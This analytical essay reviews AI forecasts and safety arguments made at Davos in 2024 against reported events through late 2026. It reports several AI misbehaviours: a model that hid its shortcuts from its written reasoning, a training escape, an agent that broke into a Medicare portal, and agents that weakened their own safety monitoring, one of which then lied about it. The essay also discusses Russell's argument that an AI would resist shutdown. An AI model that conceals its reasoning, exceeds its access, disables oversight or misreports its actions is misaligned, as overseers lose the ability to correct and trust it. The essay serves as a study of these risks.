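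Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at the end of November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of it, and that they proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or how violations would be punished. It is still more cautious than the approach Altman defended in Davos, because it requires evidence of safety before each step rather than relying on corrections afterwards.

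### Trusting a black box that explains itself

Zakaria also asked whether people would have to trust AI systems whose inner workings nobody understands. Altman replied that he could not examine the 100 trillion synapses in Zakaria's brain, but he could ask him to explain his reasoning and judge whether the steps made sense. He said AI systems would also be able to explain their reasoning in ordinary language, and that researchers would probably see more of what happens inside an AI than inside a person.

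He was right that models would learn to set out their steps. By January 2025 OpenAI was promoting a series of "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. This is enough for some purposes, such as a mathematical proof, which a reader can check line by line whether or not the model really found the result that way.

If the question is whether the model is behaving honestly, the explanation must match what the model did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which it did not. During one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

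This was one accident at one company, and written reasoning still has some value. Most of the shortcuts were still visible, and Google concluded that developers should not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But the reasoning was incomplete even at the lower figure, and training meant to improve behaviour made it less informative. Altman's comparison with people has the same weakness, since people also give sensible explanations that are not their real reasons, and we trust colleagues partly because we can check their work.

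OpenAI now relies on this kind of checking. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September 2026 that monitoring becomes more important as models take on longer and more complex tasks, according to Outlook Business. In the November proposal, the first limit on capability would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Altman said the hardest case for trust was a system that is right 99.99 percent of the time, because "you let your guard down". Attaching a plausible explanation to every answer would probably make that problem worse.

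### "Crazy points", Hiroshima and the golden goose

Altman's main lesson from the board crisis of 2023 was that people act more erratically under pressure. With every step towards very powerful AI, he said, everyone's character gets "plus 10 crazy points". He called the crisis a microcosm of what was coming, expected more strange events and wanted companies to spend more time preparing for them. His lesson supports outside oversight more than he seemed to intend, because if the people closest to AGI become less reliable as it approaches, their own judgement is a poor final safeguard. Altman instead took comfort from the strength of his team, which he said could have run the company without him.

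Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, made the panel's most quoted remark: "We don't want to see an AI Hiroshima." He did not describe how one might happen. His proposed remedies were trust, good values and a healthy partnership with regulators, which he thought social media had lacked. Most of his other remarks were about customers who wanted higher margins, including a Gucci call centre where he said Salesforce's AI had raised revenue by 30 percent.

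Jeremy Hunt, the British finance minister, worried that regulators could "kill the golden goose before it has a chance to grow". He wanted a light touch because nobody knew where AI would lead, and he hoped it would speed up vaccine development and make public services cheaper. But he also wanted to ensure that a "rogue actor" could not use AI to build nuclear weapons, and he favoured talks with China to keep it from becoming a tool of superpower rivalry. He did not explain how a light touch would prevent someone from building a nuclear weapon. Uncertainty about the future is a good reason to avoid detailed rules for ordinary products, but not to wait when the possible harm is that serious. Albert Bourla, the head of the drug company Pfizer, was more direct in saying that AI needed regulation, even though he thought its benefits clearly outweighed its risks.

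### Nadella's present and future dangers

Nadella was more interested in what AI would do for science. He told Schwab that Microsoft and an American national laboratory had used AI to find a material for a battery with 70 percent less lithium, and he hoped to compress 250 years of chemistry into 25. He also expected AI to revive economic growth, as the personal computer had. His target was 2 to 3 percent, and he claimed that, after inflation, there was "no economic growth in the world". That claim was wrong. The IMF estimates that the world economy grew by about 3 percent in 2023, so growth was already roughly at his target.

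On safety, he said that the technology industry had learned to consider a product's unintended consequences alongside its benefits, rather than wait for harm to appear. He cited OpenAI and Microsoft's alignment work before the release of GPT-4. He said that large models should be rigorously tested before launch and that existing regulations should cover their uses, so that medical rules apply to AI in medicine and financial rules to AI in banks.

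Schwab asked whether governments should regulate the technology itself or its applications, and Nadella wanted both. He said some risks were "here and now", such as deepfakes in elections and bioterrorism, and for these he favoured rules on how people use AI and spread information. He called the control problem "the existential issue", and said safety measures and regulation therefore had to exist "before anybody uses lots of compute to produce something". Training the largest models takes enormous amounts of compute, or computing power.

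This demand was stricter than it sounded, because the rules would apply before a company trains a model, when no one can yet test it. Nadella did not say how much computing power was too much or who would enforce the limit. His confidence that "nothing can outstrip our ability to govern it" was a matter of faith, and it is hard to reconcile with his own worry that people might lose control.

In 2026, the US government intervened at a later stage. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, to withdraw its two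 most advanced models for almost three weeks. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Nadella correctly predicted in the Economist interview that nation states were "absolutely going to have a say" in what was ready for deployment. But checks before release do not meet the condition he described to Schwab. The escape that led OpenAI to pause in September happened during training, before there was a product for the government to examine.

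### How the forecasts have fared

Altman became more specific about AGI after Davos, but not more consistent. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year (Fortune, 2025). The same month he called AGI "a very sloppy term" in an interview cited in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He also expected it to arrive during Donald Trump's presidency but admitted that he had moved the goalposts, as Keegan (2025) reported in *Altman*. By October he described AGI as a transition rather than a single point and set a more testable goal, "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

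Altman's "close-ish" was vague enough to be consistent with his later statements. In a Forbes profile in 2026 he said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". Days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026). The goal for 2028 has also become more modest. Altman and Pachocki now expect that AI may do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by then, alongside human researchers, The Decoder reported.

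Altman has largely abandoned the claim that AGI will change the world less than people think. As late as November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) observed that computers had passed the popular version of the Turing test (in which a machine must pass for human in conversation) and "not much about the world changed". But in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that what people can do with AI "will dwarf" what they could do with steam engines or electricity. In December 2026 he said that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). The "two-week freakout" already looks too short, since governments were restricting models in 2026 and Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards.

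His forecast about jobs has been more accurate so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found the damage concentrated among the youngest American workers. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In France, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026), permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen.

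These studies are consistent with employers hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing experienced staff, although a gap between occupations does not prove that AI caused it. They also test only part of Altman's prediction, which was about jobs after AGI arrives. By his own corrected account in 2026, AGI had not arrived.

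## LeCun's case that human-level AI was far off, and the dispute over existential risk

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought people who shared Altman's view that AGI was "reasonably close-ish" were badly mistaken. He sat on two panels in Davos on the afternoon of 16 January 2024, one of them about AI's dangers. The other, the Forum's official session, ran from 15:00 to 15:45, according to Digital Watch's *The Expanding Universe of Generative Models* (2024), and hardly touched on extinction. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, asked five AI researchers and founders how fast the technology would advance, whether AGI was a proper goal and whether companies should release their models openly.

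The safety debate took place at the AI House on the Promenade. Lakera's *AI Safety Unplugged* (2024) lists a start time equivalent to 15:45 in Davos, just as the official panel ended. LeCun debated Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Lakera reported that LeCun said AI was "nowhere near human-level intelligence" and that he would be happy to see a system as smart as a cat by the end of his career. In an interview with TIME on 26 January, a week after the meeting closed, he called the idea of existential risk "preposterous".

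Andrew Ng, who was on the official panel, wrote in *AI On the Agenda at the World Economic Forum* that in many hours of talk about regulation he had heard only one person mention extinction. He thought extinction "overwhelmingly unlikely" and hoped the fear of it was fading. The press reports of a fearful elite were mostly about other dangers, so they do not contradict him.

### From missing words to world models

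LeCun argued that the text available for training language models was running out, that text lacks most of what children learn through their senses, and that nobody yet knew how to teach machines the rest. He concluded that human-level AI was not near and that fear of it was premature.

The models behind ChatGPT are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one piece at a time and predict each piece from those before it. They learn by guessing words their developers have hidden. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, LeCun told the official panel that this approach was "saturating" because companies were already using nearly all the public text on the internet.

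Most of the panel expected progress to stay fast. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said scores on a common test had risen from the 40s and 50s to 90 in two years, and that the pace would slow without reaching a plateau. Aidan Gomez of Cohere expected progress to accelerate. Daphne Koller, who runs the drug discovery company Insitro, agreed with LeCun that data was important but thought developers had barely begun to use the data that cars, headsets and biology laboratories could supply.

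LeCun used examples from childhood to show what AI was missing. Babies need about nine months to learn that an unsupported object falls, and a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while no company had built a car that could drive itself everywhere. He has also explained the gap with Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and navigation are easy for people but hard for computers, while many tasks that people find difficult are easy for computers (MIT Technology Review). Koller added that babies learn cause and effect by interfering with things and watching the result, which language models could not do.

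LeCun said that training models on video, the obvious remedy, did not work. He had worked for nine years on getting models to predict the next frames, as language models predict the next word. A model can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but not to every possible next image. When Thompson gave the example of a dropped pen, LeCun replied that anyone can predict that it will fall, but nobody can predict its exact path. He therefore wanted systems to predict an abstract description of the scene and ignore unpredictable details.

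Such a system could acquire a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. By chaining these predictions, the system could compare sequences of actions before taking any of them. A robot clearing a table, for instance, could reject a plan that would leave the plates on the floor. LeCun said that once this worked, "nobody in their right mind would use autoregressive LLMs anymore".

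Although LeCun was sure that human-level AI was far off, he did not know how long it would take. He told the panel that the breakthroughs might come in one year, three, five or ten, and he expected much work to remain after them. He had been more definite in a post from about the end of 2023, in a collection on Hugging Face, where he explained that "not any time soon" meant "clearly not in the next 5 years".

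### Fifty times more data, or about the same?

LeCun supported the argument with a calculation that he repeated in almost every interview that month. A large model was trained on about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes in total. A person would need 150,000 to 200,000 years to read that much text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the flow of data through the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second. At that rate, the child has received about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, over 50 times as much as the text.

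LeCun has since changed the figures. By 2025 he was saying that a four-year-old had seen "as much information" as the biggest language models, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his newest version of the comparison in November 2026.

| | January 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 20 to 30 trillion tokens |
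| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 terabytes | 60 to 90 terabytes (LeCun rounds to 100) |
| Flow through the optic nerve | 20 megabytes a second | 2 megabytes a second |
| Total seen by age four | about 1,150 terabytes | about 115 terabytes |
| Child compared with model | about 58 times as much | 1.3 to 1.9 times as much |

Most of the change comes from LeCun cutting his estimate of the eye's data flow by a factor of ten, which has nothing to do with progress in AI. He still concludes that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, so the 50-fold gap cannot have been essential to that conclusion.

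Counting bytes was a poor measure anyway. Visual data is highly redundant. For example, a child staring at a bedroom wall receives nearly the same picture every second. LeCun's own remedy was to ignore most of the detail in a video, yet he counted all of it in his calculation. Children born blind acquire language and common sense without any of this data, though they can touch, hear and act on things.

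TIME's interviewer raised a different objection, that text contains the recorded knowledge of humanity while a toddler's vision contains mostly basic facts about space and objects. LeCun replied that most human knowledge never gets into text, because people learn it before they can speak. This is a better argument than the comparison of data totals, because it concerns the kind of knowledge text leaves out and would hold even if the totals were equal. But it only shows that a model trained on text will lack some abilities that a child has, and leaves open which other abilities the model can reach without them.

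### Ng's pencil and paper

On the panel, Ng compared language models to people doing arithmetic. Both often get the answer wrong if they have to multiply two large numbers immediately, but people do much better with pencil and paper. Ng expected models to improve in the same way if they had a scratchpad for intermediate steps and tools such as a web browser. He thought these would overcome some of the limits of autoregressive models in the short term, and that more fundamental changes would come later.

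The scratchpad helps with a limit that LeCun has emphasised. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it does no more computation for a hard question than for an easy one if the answers are equally short. A model that writes out fifty intermediate steps does far more computation before it answers, and each step can use the results of earlier ones. In late 2023 LeCun complained that these models go directly from prompt to answer without reasoning. Ng's proposal added the reasoning, though in words rather than in the abstract representations that LeCun preferred.

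Lee suggested attaching a search engine to models that invent facts and a mathematics program to models that calculate badly. He admitted that this "gluing" was inelegant, but he thought it could cover up many of the problems while researchers pursued world models. Gomez agreed with LeCun that current methods alone would not reach AGI. He wanted models that kept learning after release and tested ideas in the real world, and he didn't consider the obstacles to this insurmountable.

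The panel also disagreed about whether AGI should be the goal. LeCun wanted to build intelligent machines to understand intelligence, much as building aeroplanes taught people how flight works. Koller doubted that AI was teaching anyone how humans reason, and preferred to use it on biological problems that people are bad at solving. Ng pointed out that the usual definition of AGI measures digital intelligence against a biological benchmark, which makes the goal hard to reach even as the machines become very valuable. His point also weakens LeCun's comparison with a cat, since a system may surpass people at mathematics long before it can match a cat at jumping onto a shelf.

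### Would a smarter machine want power?

In an interview for the World Economic Forum podcast, LeCun said that AI systems would eventually become smarter than people, and that using them would be like having a staff of very clever assistants. Lázaro reports in *Will they dominate us?* that LeCun expected this in the coming decades and expected the machines to be obedient. He therefore disagreed with Tegmark about whether people could control such machines, as well as about when they would arrive.

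A risk can be large even if it is far off. The experts in the Forum's survey also thought serious harm from AI was years away, but they still ranked it sixth among the dangers of the next ten years. Having more time to prepare reduces the danger only if people use that time.

LeCun told TIME why he expected AI systems to obey people, and his reasons apply whenever human-level AI arrives. He said that intelligence and the desire to dominate are separate, and that many brilliant scientists have no wish to be anyone's boss. In his view, humans want power because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, while orangutans, which live mostly alone, have no such drive. He argued that an AI system would have only the goals that people gave it, and that nobody would build or buy one that wanted to rule. The interviewer pointed out that humans, not orangutans, are the dominant species.

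LeCun is probably right that intelligence alone does not create a lust for power, but safety researchers' worry does not depend on one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot achieve the goal afterwards. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are likewise useful for many goals. LeCun and Russell appeared on a panel that Tegmark moderated in Davos on 17 January, according to Imagination in Action's *World Stage*.

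Russell's objection applies especially to the architecture LeCun favours, because a system that searches for the best sequence of actions to reach a goal is much closer to the machine Russell describes than a system that predicts the next word. In response, LeCun proposed building in guardrails that every plan must satisfy, and said such systems would be "controllable, safe". He also said he could not show an example "because it doesn't work yet", so his claim about safety was a hope about future engineering that nobody could test.

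LeCun was much less hopeful about the models people were already using. At the AI House he called autoregressive LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" and said that further training could not fix them, because users would always be able to jailbreak them with prompts that get around their restrictions. This seems to conflict with his view that the danger was remote. Both views can hold if language models remain too weak to do great harm, or if something safer replaces them first. If they become powerful without being replaced, his claim that they are unsafe is a reason to worry.

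Tegmark's case required less certainty. In a public debate in 2023, he said his side was arguing only that the risk was not zero, while LeCun called it negligible (*Munk Debate on AI*). LeCun expected AI to progress gradually, from the level of a mouse upwards, with engineers correcting each system as they went. Both could accept that a catastrophe was improbable and still disagree about what to do, because a small chance of losing everything may justify expensive precautions. But the risk is also above zero for many dangers that nobody spends money on, so Tegmark needed to show that the risk from AI was substantial to justify a pause.

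At the AI House he also talked about nearer dangers, predicting "some really hardcore deep fakes" in that year's elections, but this forecast turned out to be exaggerated. Semafor's *Real talk about AI at Davos*, written by the panel's moderator, quotes Tegmark as saying that people who knew their arguments from Twitter did not realise how much the two agreed on, though the moderator added that they mostly disagreed.

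Tegmark returned to Davos in later years with a more practical case. He told an Axios event in January 2025 that it was not "a foregone conclusion" that people would build machines that could outsmart everyone. According to Digital Watch's *Town Hall*, he argued in 2026 that AI companies should face binding safety standards, as drug and car makers do. That proposal is closer to Nadella's call for rules before training.

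### Who should hold the models

An open-source model, as the speakers used the term, is one that others can download, run and modify. LeCun told the official panel that shared infrastructure usually becomes open, as much of the internet's software did, because openness makes it safer and speeds up improvement. He also favored open models for a political reason. He expected AI assistants to control most of what people read and see, and thought a few companies on the American West Coast should not decide what those assistants say. He thought people need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a diverse press.

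Meta was giving away its Llama models at the time, so LeCun's principles suited his employer. Thompson teased him about it, asking whether everyone agreed with Facebook's chief AI researcher that power should flow away from large West Coast companies.

Everyone on the panel wanted open models to exist. Lee said that students, professors and hobbyists would otherwise have nothing to learn from, and Koller said that a few companies' models might be the wrong foundation for other people's inventions. Ng disagreed with LeCun's claim that infrastructure becomes open by itself, noting that chip designs are closed and a few firms own the cloud. He said that openness was a political choice, and that companies that did not want to compete with free models were spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars lobbying against it. He saw "a significantly greater risk of overregulation than underregulation".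 In his newsletter he warned that compulsory testing, reporting and licensing could destroy innovation without reducing harm much.

Gomez took a middle position, arguing that some models should be open so that newcomers could experiment and challenge the large companies, but that businesses should be free to keep others closed. He said he did not know many people who wanted to ban open models, though he agreed with Thompson that some proposed rules would concentrate power by imposing costs only large firms could bear. Tegmark also said at the AI House that the choice was not between opening everything and opening nothing.

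A developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. When TIME suggested that attack might be easier than defence, LeCun cited a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that current models did not make it easier to plan a biological attack. He conceded that future systems were "a different story". His argument about those depended on defenders having better AI than attackers, or "my good AI against your bad AI". That may work against spam and disinformation, which Meta already used AI to filter. It is less reassuring about a pathogen, because a defender with better software still has to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Semafor reported that the audience at a Politico debate in Davos began on the side of open source and ended in favour of closed models.

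### The forecasts in late 2026

Some of what LeCun said about language models in January 2024 has turned out to be wrong. He told TIME that they "can't really reason", could not plan anything beyond what they had trained on, and could not invent new things. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026)). The agents could not have produced it by repeating public text.

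Brumfiel (2026) reports in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians complained they had learned little from the solution. That is a fair criticism of the proof as an explanation, but the solution still counts against the claim that such systems cannot find anything new.

Progress outside mathematics has also been fast. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this length had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. In 2024 Ng had described agents that might work alone for half an hour as "not totally working right now".

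LeCun was partly right about the shortage of text. By his own figures, the amount used in training only doubled or tripled between 2024 and 2026. But he was wrong to infer that the approach was saturating, because developers found other ways to improve it. Several of these, including written reasoning, tools and agents, resembled Ng's suggestions. LeCun could fairly reply that such systems are no longer purely autoregressive models, but they are still built on language models rather than the world models he thought necessary.

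He now accepts part of this. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language models excel at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while the real world is far less predictable, according to IT之家. But "predictable" does not seem to describe a proof that had eluded mathematicians for decades. Models probably excel in these fields because proofs and programs can be checked, so a system can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. METR's results have the same limitation, since most of its tasks involve software, and they do not show that a machine can do physical tasks such as clearing a dinner table.

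LeCun's claim about the physical world has therefore held up better. In Seoul he was still pointing out that no robot can do a new task without training and no car can drive itself everywhere. His claim that world models will replace LLMs remains untested. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which hopes to learn such models from video. His prediction of "not in the next 5 years" runs until about the end of 2028.

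At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, partly agreed with LeCun. He said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI and might need one or two more breakthroughs, and he predicted AGI in five to ten years. By October he expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). LeCun has moved much less. In spring 2026 he told Brown University (2026) that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis's change is more informative because he shared many of LeCun's doubts about current models and still shortened his forecast as the results came in.

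The safety dispute also has new evidence. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until September (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). In two other cases agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the agents were harmlessly over-persistent but had no satisfying explanation.

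None of these agents is known to have wanted power, which is consistent with LeCun's view of intelligence. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the breach minor, and OpenAI found and published the cases, which is roughly what one would expect if engineers can correct AI gradually. But LeCun also said that AI systems would be subservient because people set their goals. The monitoring cases are evidence against that, because the agents had ordinary instructions and still interfered with the people overseeing them. Russell's argument does not require AI systems to have any more sinister motive, although small failures do not prove that a large one will follow.

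LeCun offered a possible explanation in January 2026, when he said he could not imagine building agents that could not predict the consequences of their actions, though companies had built them anyway. If he is right about the cause, better world models might prevent some accidents. They would not obviously stop an agent from lying about what it had done, and an agent that predicts consequences well could also predict when it would be caught. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about the rogue incidents that October, and they had not changed his mind.
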